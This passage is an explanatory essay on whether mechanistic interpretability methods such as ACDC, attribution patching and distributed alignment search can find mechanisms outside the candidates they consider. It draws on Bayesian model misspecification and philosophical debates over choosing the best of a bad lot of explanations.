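# Whether interpretability methods can recover mechanisms absent from their hypothesis set

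## How do researchers arrive at an explanation of a network, and when is the set of candidates fixed?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose constants, called parameters, are set by an automatic training process rather than by a programmer. Developers choose the training data and procedure, but they do not choose, and usually do not know, how the finished network adds two numbers or picks the right name to end a sentence. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this distance between what models do and what people understand about how they do it the "interpretability gap".

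Anyone with a copy of a network can record every number in it. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, called activations. Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carry a vector of activations for each token from layer to layer. Attention heads move information from one token's vector to another's, and blocks called MLPs transform each vector in place. But a full record of these numbers would do little to explain the network, just as a record of the voltages in a computer chip would do little to show which sorting algorithm it is running.

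Researchers want to find the mechanism, which is the computation inside the network that produces a given behaviour, described as steps and intermediate variables. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, divide a proposed mechanism into a "what", the algorithm, and a "where", a claim about which part of the network carries out each step. In their example of a vision system that recognises rectangles, some modules detect edges, others detect right angles, and a final component checks that there are four right angles. Each proposed mechanism is a candidate explanation, and a method's hypothesis set is all the candidate explanations it could return.

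Every hypothesis that researchers consider can be wrong. A network that adds 17 and 25 correctly might carry the one, or it might use a method that nobody on the research team has thought of. If the team tests three versions of carrying, one will still fit best, even if all three are wrong. Whether the procedure would reveal the error or lead the team to the right explanation depends a good deal on how candidates enter the set.

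### Generating, filtering and comparing

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes reverse engineering as a cycle. Researchers decompose the network into parts, describe what each part does, and validate the descriptions. When a description fails, they revise either the description or the decomposition.

For the problem of missing candidates, it is more useful to divide the process into generating, filtering and comparing. Generating a candidate means either writing it down or choosing a general form that covers it. Filtering means discarding candidates that fail a test. Comparing means scoring and ranking those that remain.

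Only generation adds candidate explanations to the set. The field's vocabulary obscures this, because some of the best-known techniques with "discovery" in their names are filters that start from the whole network and delete parts of it. Sharkey and colleagues observe that the rounds of guessing and testing rarely appear in published papers, so the reader sees only the final description. A reader can therefore usually check how well the winning explanation scored, but often can't check which alternatives it was compared with.

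### Interventions, and the two scores built on them

Filtering and comparing both rely on experiments in which researchers change something inside a running network. The crudest is ablation, which sets a component's activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs, to see how the output changes. Activation patching is more delicate. Researchers store an activation from a run on one prompt and insert it while the network processes another. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of taking activations from "the capital of Italy is" and inserting them into a run on "the capital of France is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the inserted activations carried something that distinguishes the two prompts.

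An interchange intervention is a patch whose result the researcher compares with a prediction from the candidate explanation. The inserted value is always one that the network produced on another input. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) prefer such values to zeros and averages, citing the argument that these take a network too far from any state it could reach.

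*MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), works through an example with two-digit addition. The candidate algorithm contains a variable, Carry, which is 1 when the ones digits overflow and 0 otherwise. The base input is 17 + 25, where Carry is 1, and the source input is 30 + 47, where Carry is 0. Setting Carry to 0 while the algorithm works on 17 + 25 changes its output from 42 to 32. Researchers then make the corresponding change to the network by copying the activations that supposedly hold the carry from the run on 30 + 47 into the run on 17 + 25. An output of 32 counts in favour of the explanation, and any other output counts against it.

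None of this is possible without an alignment map, the function that says which part of the network's activity stands for which variable of the explanation. Given such a map, researchers repeat the experiment over many pairs of inputs. The share of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = (1 / |P|) × Σ 1[ A(b; X ← s) = N(b; V ← s) ]

The sum runs over all pairs (b, s) of a base and a source input in the test set P. A(b; X ← s) is the algorithm's output on b when variable X is set to its value on s. N(b; V ← s) is the network's output on b, translated into the algorithm's terms, when the aligned activations V are set to their values on s. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. An IIA of 1 means the explanation correctly predicted the network's output, in the algorithm's terms, for every intervention in the test set.

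The other common score applies to circuits. A circuit is a subgraph of the network's components and connections that, according to the researchers, produces the behaviour. Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit reproduces the full network's outputs when everything outside the circuit is replaced. Mueller and colleagues write it as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where C is the circuit, N is the full network, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. The quantity m is the gap between the scores the model gives to two answers, the one that is right for the original prompt and the one that is right for the altered prompt. Suppose the gap is 4 in the full network, 0 with everything ablated and 3 in the circuit. Then f is 0.75, and the circuit recovers three quarters of the behaviour. Other researchers compare whole output distributions, or simply count errors. Méloux and colleagues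 define circuit error as the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

Both scores depend on the prompts, so the choice of prompts is the first point at which a component can be excluded without being tested. A patch from Italy to France can reveal only components whose activity differs between the two prompts. It can't detect whatever represents the fact that the answer is a city, because that stays the same in both runs. Mueller and colleagues make a related point about indirect object identification (IOI), a much-studied sentence-completion task in which the model must finish "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". If the altered prompt swaps in a random name, the experiment measures how the model picks the right name over a random one, rather than how it produces the right name at all.

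### First where, then what

Méloux and colleagues sort existing methods into two strategies. In one, which they call where-then-what, researchers first find a circuit and then interpret it. Conmy and colleagues break the usual workflow into steps.

The search for an explanation starts with a behaviour, a set of prompts and a metric. One example comes from earlier work on GPT-2 Small, a small, heavily studied language model. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", the model continues with a two-digit number above 17. The metric is the probability the model assigns to years above 17 minus the probability it assigns to the rest. A second set of prompts, the corrupted set, contains nothing that rules out any particular ending, and it supplies the values for patching.

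This choice of task limits what researchers can find. If the network compares years using a more general mechanism, researchers will see only that use of it in their prompts. Sharkey and colleagues object that the task is a human concept, which the network may not share. They also criticize "streetlight interpretability", in which researchers pick tasks because they are easy to define and study, which gives a misleading impression of how hard an arbitrary task would be to study.

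Next, researchers decide what counts as a part. They represent the network as a graph whose nodes might be attention heads and MLPs, individual neurons, or separate copies of each head for each token position. No subgraph can cleanly isolate a mechanism whose parts don't correspond to whole nodes. This is a real concern because single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things.

A sparse autoencoder is one attempt to get better nodes. It is a small auxiliary network that rewrites an activation vector x as a much longer list of features, most of which are zero on any given input. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) writes the features as f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the reconstruction as x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises large feature values, which pushes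 most of them to zero. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers had applied the technique to models with billions of parameters by mid-2024. Researchers don't have to name the features in advance, but the reconstruction is always a weighted sum of fixed directions, so anything the network represents in another way can't appear as a single feature.

With the graph in place, the pruning can start. Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC), the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, begins with the complete graph and works backwards from the output. At each node it takes the incoming connections one at a time and replaces the value on that connection with its value from a corrupted prompt. It then measures how far the output distribution has moved from that of the full network. Write D(H) for that distance, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, when only the connections in H are intact. ACDC deletes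 connection e for good if

D(H without e) − D(H) < τ

where τ is a threshold that the user sets. On the year-comparison task the procedure kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. All 68 belonged to the circuit that people had already found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types.

That is a good result, but agreement with a known circuit can't show that the algorithm would find a mechanism that earlier researchers missed. The paper acknowledges that the hand-made circuits probably include superfluous connections and lack some important ones, which makes them an unreliable standard for comparison.

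ACDC also tests only a tiny fraction of the possible subgraphs. A graph with 32,000 connections has 2^32,000 subgraphs, and ACDC tests each connection at most once, in a fixed order. In one case the order changed the outcome. The type of patch could matter even more. On two toy models with known algorithms, ACDC did poorly when it patched in values from corrupted prompts but recovered the circuit perfectly when it patched in zeros.

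Some components are lost because of how the search scores connections. The IOI circuit contains "negative" heads, which push against the correct answer. ACDC did not recover these heads when it scored connections by the gap between the right and wrong names, and it recovered them only at very small thresholds when it used KL divergence. Subgraphs with negative heads were in the hypothesis set, but the filter removed them. A better search can fix this failure, unlike one in which the hypothesis set never contained the right candidate.

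ACDC is slow because it needs a separate run of the network for every connection it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead estimates each connection's effect. It multiplies the difference between the connection's values on the clean and corrupted prompts by the gradient, the rate at which the metric responds to a small change in that value. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) explains that two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every connection. The user then keeps the highest-scoring connections.

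Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found that EAP identified circuits better than ACDC did. They called this surprising because EAP only approximates the quantity that ACDC measures. They suggest running EAP first and then ACDC on what remains. This is a sensible way to save computation, but a connection that EAP badly underestimates never gets an exact test. EAP also scores each connection as if the others were unchanged, so two connections that can substitute for each other may both seem unimportant. The metric must also have a nonzero gradient on the clean prompt, which rules out KL divergence from the original model because it is at its minimum there.

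These methods locate the parts of a network involved in a behavior but don't explain what those parts do. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) names this as the major downside of the automated methods, which do not yet assign interpretations to nodes. People interpret the nodes, and Sharkey and colleagues describe that work as intuition followed by custom experiments. Researchers commonly collect the inputs on which a component is most active and look for what they share, but their reading depends on what they already believe. In one study that Sharkey and colleagues cite, human annotators gave dramatically different meanings to the same directions in BERT, an older language model, depending on which dataset the examples came from. So the algorithm in the final explanation is one that somebody could think of while looking at a particular set of examples,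 and the search that produced the circuit did not help them think of others.

### First what, then where

In the strategy that Méloux and colleagues call what-then-where, researchers first write down an algorithm that would solve the task, then look for where its variables might be represented in the network. Early versions searched by brute force, matching each variable with its own group of neurons.

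*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a tiny network that computes the logical AND of two inputs, p and q, each 0 or 1. The network has two hidden neurons, h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q, and outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. The candidate algorithm stores p in one variable and q in another, then computes their AND.

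If we align the first variable with h₁, we can test the explanation using the base input p = 0, q = 1 and the source input p = 1, q = 1. The algorithm predicts "true" when its first variable is switched to 1. In the network, h₁ from the source is 0.60 and h₂ from the base is 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, so the network outputs "false" and the explanation fails this test.

Yet the explanation is correct. The weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds a mixture of both. If we rotate the activations back and patch along the new axes, every intervention matches. Geiger and colleagues call the earlier negative result spurious because it came from an arbitrary choice of axes. Even with the wrong alignment, only the pair above fails out of the sixteen possible pairs of base and source, so the IIA for that variable is still 15/16, or about 94 per cent.

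Distributed alignment search (DAS), which the same paper introduces, learns the rotation instead of guessing it. The user picks an algorithm, a layer, and the number of dimensions to give each variable. For each pair of inputs, DAS rotates the base and source activations with a matrix R, copies the chosen dimensions from source to base, rotates back, and runs the rest of the network. It then compares the output with the algorithm's prediction and adjusts R by gradient descent to reduce the mismatch. The network and the algorithm both stay fixed, so the search changes only where in the layer DAS looks for the algorithm's variables.

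DAS also restricts the form that a variable's location in the network can take. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as testing the hypothesis that some transformation splits the network's state into orthogonal subspaces, one for each variable and one for leftover activity. In standard DAS the transformation is a rotation, so the subspaces are linear. Geiger and colleagues point out that invertible nonlinear transformations would also fit the definitions but are harder to implement efficiently. A variant called Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the size of each subspace so that the user doesn't have to search for it by hand, but the subspaces are still linear.

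Researchers also choose beforehand where in the network to look. In an experiment with BERT, Geiger and colleagues searched only the token used for classification, because a rotation matrix covering all tokens would have been too large. For most of their benchmark tasks, Mueller and colleagues searched every layer but only a few hand-picked token positions. They also excluded every input that the model answered incorrectly, so their tests don't cover what the mechanism does when it fails.

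The list of algorithms is the tightest restriction. Geiger and colleagues mainly studied hierarchical equality. Given four objects, the task is to decide whether the first pair and the second pair stand in the same relation, both equal or both unequal. They tested three algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly. As intermediate steps, the first, which is the natural solution, computes both equalities, the second computes only the equality of the left pair, and the third stores only the identity of the first object. Using eight dimensions in the first layer of a small network, the algorithms reached IIAs of 1.00, 0.90 and 0.52 respectively, where 0.50 is chance. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that there are "obviously many other high-level models of this task".

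In their other experiment, the BERT model had to judge whether one sentence entails another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". An algorithm with one variable for negation and one for whether the first word entails the second reached an IIA of 1.00, which suggested that the network had computed the entailment relation at that point. The researchers then tested whether the subspace for that relation would split into two smaller ones, each holding only the identity of a word. It did, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98, so the apparent representation of entailment was closer to a pair of stored words. The perfect score was compatible with both readings, and the researchers found the simpler one because they thought to test for it. The same test on the equality task gave a result at chance.

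Méloux and colleagues write that "no systematic method exists for choosing which candidate algorithms to test". In earlier work, researchers proposed a few by hand. Even for exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, Méloux and colleagues count 56 formulas with at most three levels of logic gates. They could go through them all only because their networks were tiny.

Probes belong to the same family, but they test for single concepts rather than whole algorithms. A probe is a simple classifier, often linear, that researchers train to predict a labelled concept, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, from a network's activations. Since it needs labels, it can find only concepts that somebody has already defined. Sharkey and colleagues add that a successful probe shows correlation, so the information is present but the network may not use it.

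### Explicit and implicit hypothesis sets

A hypothesis set is explicit when researchers list its members, as with the three algorithms for hierarchical equality. It is implicit when the form of the method determines which explanations it can produce. ACDC's implicit set contains every subgraph of the chosen graph, and a sparse autoencoder's contains every sparse code of a given size built from fixed directions. DAS has an explicit list of algorithms and an implicit set of alignments for each.

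Omissions from an explicit list are fairly easy to spot, at least in principle, because a reader can look at three algorithms and think of a fourth. Implicit sets can also leave out the right explanation, but this is harder to notice when a method chooses among 2^32,000 subgraphs or all rotations of a space with hundreds of dimensions. For example, no rotation will isolate a variable that the network stores in a curved, nonlinear way.

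The two kinds of omission can also be hard to tell apart. When Mueller and colleagues searched for the carry variable in two language models, one scored at chance and the other, Llama 3.1, reached 65 per cent in its best layer. They suggest that the models may not carry at all, in which case the explicit list lacked the right algorithm. Alternatively, the models may carry in a nonlinear format, in which case the implicit set lacked the right alignment.

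Even if the set of candidates is universal, the search through it is restricted. Logic circuits of unlimited size can express any function from binary inputs to binary outputs, but nobody can search all of them to explain a network of realistic size. Any workable search needs a rule for what to try first and when to stop, and that rule leaves some candidates untested.

Within a single pass, researchers fix the set of candidates before they compute any scores, by choosing the task, the prompts, the graph or list of algorithms, and the permitted form of alignment. They can change the set between passes. In the workflow that Conmy and colleagues describe, researchers repeat the steps with slightly different prompts or a different level of detail until they are satisfied with the explanation. If a false explanation scores badly, they will probably look for a new one, but if it scores well, they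 stop searching.

### Selection, detection and construction

In interpretability, "recovering" a mechanism can mean any of three things. Let H be the hypothesis set and M the true mechanism at the chosen level of detail.

- **Selection:** M is in H, and the method picks it out.
- **Detection:** M is not in H, and the method gives notice of that.
- **Construction:** M is not in H, and the method produces it anyway.

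Statisticians call H misspecified when none of its members is true. If the equality network had used some fourth algorithm, ranking the three candidates would still have produced a winner. Detection would have meant concluding from the evidence that none of the three was right, and construction would have meant writing down the fourth. Both would naturally start from the residual, the part of the network's behaviour under the chosen tests that an explanation gets wrong.

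Even when M is in the set and scores perfectly, selection can fail to single it out, because several incompatible explanations may pass the same tests equally well. This problem is called non-identifiability, and Méloux and colleagues found it to be common in the small networks they could search exhaustively.

Most existing work aims at selection. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) write in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* that in most applications of causal abstraction, the theory behind IIA, an expert proposes a model and then tests it. Li and colleagues call the usual workflow "largely evaluative rather than constructive". Researchers can use it to find out that a hypothesis is imperfect, but not how to improve it. Both papers try to overcome this limitation. Saulus and colleagues learn the high-level model from measurements of the low-level system, so an expert doesn't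 have to list candidates. However, they assume that the underlying causal graph has a simple structure (low rank), and this assumption implicitly defines a set of candidates.

A method with an implicit set of candidates regularly returns mechanisms that no person had proposed. ACDC, for example, helped researchers find an unexpected circuit in GPT-2 Small for predicting gendered pronouns. The circuit was still a subgraph of the graph they had drawn, so by the definitions above ACDC selected it rather than constructed it. To construct a mechanism, ACDC would have had to return something the graph could not express, such as a variable spread across several heads in a way that no choice of connections isolates. The same test applies to a language-model agent that writes its own hypotheses, but it is much harder to say what the agent could have written and therefore what was absent.

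## What can ranking the candidates show when all of them are false?

A ranking only orders the candidates relative to one another, so one comes first even if all of them are false. To learn whether the true mechanism is among them, researchers need some other measure.

### Risk and residual risk

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) offers definitions that cover most interpretability methods. The title refers to a neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found that a standard analysis reported brain regions predictive of social emotions. The paper treats an explanation as a surrogate model, a simpler stand-in that should answer questions about the network correctly. Three choices define an interpretability task:

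- **μ, a distribution of queries.** A query is any well-defined question about the network, such as what it would output if a researcher forced one activation to a given value.
- **H, the class of admissible explanations.** This is the hypothesis set.
- **D, an error measure.** It gives the distance between the explanation's answer to a query and the network's actual behaviour.

Write N(q) for the true answer to query q and S_e(q) for the answer that explanation e implies. The risk of e is its average error over the queries:

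L(e) = average of D( N(q), S_e(q) ) over queries q drawn from μ

The best explanation is the member of H with the lowest risk, and its risk is the residual risk of the task. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) equals 1 − L(e) when μ is uniform over interchange interventions and D is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. Circuit faithfulness and probe accuracy also fit this scheme, with different queries and error measures.

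The definition of the minimiser doesn't refer to the true mechanism, M. Any finite list of risks has a smallest entry, so if M is deleted from the candidates, the same procedure returns the runner-up in the same format.

The residual risk is more informative. If M is in H and answers every query exactly, the residual risk is zero, so a residual risk above zero implies that M is missing from H. A residual risk of zero doesn't show that M is in H, because a false explanation can also reach zero on a limited set of queries. Researchers also never observe the minimum, only the lowest risk their search found. For example, in the small AND network described earlier, the correct algorithm scored 15/16 on one variable because the alignment was wrong.

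*The Dead Salmons* asks researchers to report the residual risk of the explanation they select. It also asks them to declare the class they searched, so that readers can treat a short list of candidates as an assumption rather than a finding. Reporting only that one algorithm "fits best" leaves out both the risk and the class.

### Odds of 10^17 to 1 for a false explanation

Researchers might hope that probabilities would do better than raw scores. In Bayesian inference, each candidate starts with a prior probability, and the data turn it into a posterior probability. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, give the standard formula for a list of candidate models:

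P(model k | data) = P(model k) × P(data | model k) / Σ P(model j) × P(data | model j)

The sum in the denominator covers only the listed models, so their posterior probabilities always add up to 1 and an unlisted model gets no probability. If the data become a million times less probable under every candidate, that factor cancels between the numerator and denominator, and the posteriors stay the same.

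Suppose a team tests two candidate explanations on 100 interchange tests, each with a yes-or-no outcome. The team expects even a true explanation to get some tests wrong, perhaps because the alignment map is slightly off, so it assumes that a true explanation has an independent 10 per cent chance of error on each test. Candidate A gets 22 tests wrong and candidate B gets 40 wrong.

The probability of these results is 0.1^22 × 0.9^78 if A is true and 0.1^40 × 0.9^60 if B is true. With equal priors, the odds for A over B are the ratio of these probabilities, (0.9/0.1)^18, or 9^18.

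| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions in 100 tests | 22 | 40 |
| Probability of the results if the candidate is true | 2.7 × 10^−26 | 1.8 × 10^−43 |
| Posterior probability, equal priors | almost exactly 1 | 7 × 10^−18 |
| Chance that a true candidate would do this badly or worse | 3 in 10,000 | 3 in 10^15 |

The odds favour A by about 1.5 × 10^17 to 1, but a test of absolute fit rejects both candidates. A true candidate would be wrong on about 10 tests, give or take 3, and on 22 or more only about 3 times in 10,000.

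The two results are consistent because the odds compare the candidates on the assumption that one of them is true, and the test of fit doesn't make that assumption. A reader could mistake a posterior probability of 0.99999999999999999, which depends on the assumption, for evidence that the favored candidate is true.

That number means little, because adding another candidate can overturn it. Suppose a colleague proposes a third candidate, C, which is wrong on only 10 of the same tests, and the team considers C a million times less plausible than A beforehand. The odds for C over A are still 9^12 divided by a million, or about 280,000 to 1. A's probability falls from near-certainty to almost nothing, although nobody has run a new test.

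*The Dead Salmons* recommends expressing uncertainty with posterior distributions over explanations. These are useful when several listed explanations fit equally well, because the posterior stays spread across them. But the spread reflects only uncertainty among the members of H. A sharp posterior, like the one for A, can accompany a bad fit, so the residual risk needs to be reported separately.

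### More tests make it worse

If a ranking can mislead a team after 100 tests, it can mislead them more after 10,000. Suppose A keeps failing on 22 per cent of tests and B on 40 per cent. The odds for A over B then grow as 9^(0.18n), where n is the number of tests, even though both are false. After 1,000 tests they are about 10^171 to 1.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied how a posterior behaves as data accumulate, without assuming that the model is correct. Under certain conditions, the posterior becomes confined to a set that Berk called the asymptotic carrier. When the model is correct, this set contains only the true value. When it is incorrect, the set may contain several points, and the posterior need not converge to any one of them. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian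 Statistics*, showed for much larger classes of models that the posterior concentrates near the members closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, though even these may be far from it.

A simple example illustrates Berk's point about not settling down. If A and B are both false, each might be wrong on 22 per cent of tests in the long run, but never on the same test. The odds between them are 9 raised to the difference in their error counts, and this difference drifts up and down like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. After 10,000 tests, a difference of 66 is ordinary, and it gives odds of about 10^63 to 1. The team would be almost certain of one explanation, and after enough further tests it might be almost certain of the other.

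Gelman and Shalizi call the gap between such calculations and the people who use them a "Bayesian principal-agent problem". The agent is the idealised reasoner implemented in the software, which assumes that one of its hypotheses is exactly true. The principal is the scientist, who does not believe that any of them is. If the scientist accepts the agent's conclusions without accepting this assumption, the 10^17 has no clear meaning.

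### The best of a bad lot

Philosophers of science know this difficulty from inference to the best explanation, the rule that we should believe the hypothesis that explains the evidence better than its available rivals. Bas van Fraassen objected in 1989 that all the available hypotheses may be false, in which case we would be choosing the best of a bad lot. In *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (1997), Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, including van Fraassen himself, grant for the sake of argument that the best of all possible explanations is generally true. But people can only choose among the explanations they have thought of, so they can conclude that their choice is true only if they also assume that the best possible explanation is among them.

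In *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, Dellsén adapts an example from van Fraassen. Someone hears scratching in the wall and the patter of little feet, and notices that cheese keeps disappearing. They consider three hypotheses: that somebody is playing an elaborate prank, that they are hallucinating and losing their memory, and that the cheese has come to life. They correctly rank the prank as the best of the three, but all three are false because the cause is a mouse, which they had not considered.

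Kyle Stanford argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* that scientists are normally in this position without knowing it. His evidence is the history of science. Mechanics passed from Aristotle's theory to Descartes's, then to Newton's and on to contemporary physics. At each stage, the available evidence also supported the later theories, but nobody had conceived of them yet. Stanford generalises from such cases that, since scientists have repeatedly failed to conceive of all the theories their evidence supported, they are probably failing to do so now. He calls this argument the New Induction.

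Stanford's argument is more worrying for interpretability than the mere possibility of a bad lot. The unconceived rivals he describes make different predictions from the accepted theory, unlike exotic theories built to match all of its predictions. A future experiment could distinguish such a rival from the accepted theory, but nobody runs it because nobody has thought of the rival.

Stanford concedes that history provides fallible evidence, not proof, and several philosophers doubt that the induction applies to present theories. Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, argues that the risk depends on social and historical factors, such as how a research community is organised and how long ago the theory appeared. That seems right, but it gives little reassurance about interpretability, where a claim about how one language model performs one task may be a year old and only one team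 may have looked for alternatives.

### Can the ranking be rescued?

Peter Lipton, a leading defender of inference to the best explanation, replied that we can always compare a hypothesis with its negation. One of the two must be true, so a set of candidates that includes both can't be entirely false.

Dellsén answers that negations don't explain anything. Suppose you come home to find the lock broken, the furniture overturned and the valuables gone. The hypothesis that someone broke in explains all of this and its negation explains none of it, so the hypothesis ranks above its negation, as would any other hypothesis that explained the facts. Lipton's more elaborate version takes a stronger claim, such as a break-in at a particular time, and ranks that above the negation. But this requires the same comparison that was unworkable to begin with.

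In Bayesian terms, the negation is a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above". It can have a prior probability like any other candidate, but its likelihood is undefined without further assumptions, because "some other mechanism" doesn't imply how probable each test result is. In the example with 100 tests, if each outcome is a coin toss under the catch-all, the results have a probability of 0.5^100, and they are about 34,000 times more probable under A. If A's predictions instead fail at some unknown rate under the catch-all, with every rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely beforehand, the results are 50 times more probable under the catch-all than under A.

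Changing the catch-all therefore reverses the verdict on A, and no actual mechanism gives a basis for choosing one catch-all over the other. The second gives the sensible answer, but only because comparing A with it amounts to checking A's error rate, which is a test of absolute fit written in Bayesian notation.

Lipton's other reply is that scientists need roughly true background beliefs to rank theories reliably, and that those beliefs came from earlier rounds of proposing and ranking theories. Anyone who trusts the ranking should therefore also trust scientists to propose true theories.

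Dellsén objects that "reliable" ranking could mean ranking theories by the available evidence or by their closeness to the truth. Scientists could reliably do the first even if their background beliefs were radically false, because evidence can be misleading. Nobody can do the second directly. Geologists, for example, had good reasons to rank fixed continents above continental drift until new evidence emerged in the 1950s and 1960s.

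Interpretability researchers are unusual in being certain of some of their background knowledge, because they have the network's architecture and parameters. For example, they don't have to infer that attention heads move information between tokens. But the background beliefs that shape the candidates, such as the idea that networks store variables along straight directions, came from earlier guesses. Lipton's argument would need those beliefs to be true as well.

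Another defender of the rule, Jonah Schupbach, says that the objection blames a form of inference for its poor inputs, and that any inference could be faulted in the same way. Dellsén replies that the premises in the mouse case are all true. There was scratching, and the prank was the best of the three explanations considered. A good inference should not lead from true premises to an improbable conclusion.

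The remaining proposals change the rule. Alan Musgrave suggested inferring the best explanation only if it is also good enough, but Dellsén complains that nobody has defined "good enough". Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, would allow the inference only to people with certain justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations, which postpones it until fairly late in an inquiry. Dellsén prefers to weaken the conclusion by treating the best candidate as a working hypothesis for organising further research.

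Musgrave's condition is the most promising for interpretability because it can be defined precisely in terms of risk. For example, a team can announce before testing that it will reject any explanation with an error rate above 10 per cent. Davey's condition is harder to check because published papers rarely show which alternatives a team considered.

### When nobody has found an alternative

Many philosophers are unmoved by rival theories that exist only in principle. Philip Kitcher's response was to ask critics to "give us a rival explanation", and only then to consider whether it is serious. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) go further in *The No Alternatives Argument*, arguing that a failed search for rivals is evidence for a theory.

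Their argument uses four variables. T is the proposition that the theory is empirically adequate, meaning consistent with all past and future observations. Y is the unknown number of adequate alternatives that satisfy the same constraints and fit the existing data. F is the observation that scientists have looked for an alternative and not found one. D is the difficulty of the problem, which also covers the scientists' abilities and resources.

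Dawid and colleagues assume that Y and D are independent, and that F bears on T only through Y. They also assume that having more alternatives never raises the probability of a failed search or the probability that the theory in hand is adequate. For at least one pair of values of Y that the scientists consider possible, both probabilities must be strictly lower at the higher value. Under these assumptions, P(T | F) > P(T). They prove this by writing the difference P(T and F) − P(T)P(F) as a sum over pairs of possible values of Y. Each term multiplies the change in T's probability between the two values by the change in F's, and the two changes never have opposite signs, so no term is negative. The result still holds if there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as this isn't certain. *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proves a more general version that doesn't assume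 Y and D are independent.

So failing to find rivals to a theory can count as evidence for it, but how much it counts depends on D. For example, suppose a theory has either no alternatives or ten, with equal probability. It is adequate with probability 0.9 if there are none and 0.1 if there are ten, so its starting probability is 0.5. If there are ten, a search for them fails with probability 0.2 when the problem is easy and 0.95 when it is hard.

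If scientists know the problem is easy, a failed search raises the theory's probability from 0.50 to 0.77. If they know it is hard, the probability rises only to 0.51. If they consider easy and hard equally likely, it rises to 0.61, but the probability that the problem is hard also rises, to 0.62. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that the failed search may support "this is too complicated for us" more than it supports the theory.

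Their remedy is to look at the field's track record. If similar theories in the field have repeatedly made correct predictions, this suggests that such theories have few alternatives. In *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, Dawid argues that the priors the argument needs are plausible in a successful research field.

Interpretability probably can't benefit much from the argument yet. The argument requires a serious search and a theory that fits the data, so it can't help candidate A, which is wrong on 22 tests. For an explanation that does fit, the difficulty of the problem is itself in dispute. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) conjecture that people can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. If this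 is false for some network, people will find no good rival to their explanation because they couldn't have thought of it.

Dawid and colleagues also count two theories as one if they make the same predictions. This is sensible in physics, but it makes the argument less useful for finding out which of two algorithms a network runs when both pass all the available tests.

### Criticism as a separate job

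Statisticians have mostly dealt with missing models differently, by adding a step after the ranking. Box (1982), in *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, divided inference into estimation and criticism. Estimation means working out a model's parameters while taking the model as given, and Box thought Bayesian methods were right for this. Criticism means checking whether the data are plausible under the model, for which he used sampling theory, the branch of statistics that calculates how often a true model would produce results as extreme as those observed. In the example with 100 tests, the 10^17 comes from estimation and the 3 in 10,000 from criticism.

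Gelman and Shalizi, working in Box's tradition, illustrate the division of labour with their work on income and voting in the United States. They began with a model in which states differed in how Republican they were, but income had the same effect everywhere. When they plotted the model's curves against each state's survey averages, the fit was poor. They then let the effect of income vary by state, and found that the voting gap between rich and poor was much wider in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich states such as Connecticut.

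They stress that they never calculated the probability that any of the models was true. They could not have found the problem by computing a posterior over versions of the first model, because every version shared the faulty assumption. After the 2008 election the improved model also failed, and they allowed for curves that bend and even reverse direction.

The plots showed that something was wrong with the model and roughly where. People then used what they knew about statistics and politics to construct a new one. In interpretability terms, the check achieved detection, and construction was a separate step that the check made easier.

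However, Gelman and Shalizi remark that all models used in social science are false, and that with enough data an analyst could reject any of them as firmly as they liked. A failed check would then be no more informative than a ranking that always selects a candidate. SAS's *Did George Box say, "All models are wrong, but some are useful"?* (2025) traces Box's answer to a 1976 article, which said that since every model is wrong, scientists should be "alert to what is importantly wrong". A significance test cannot determine which errors are important, because that depends on what the model is for.

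### What is different about a network

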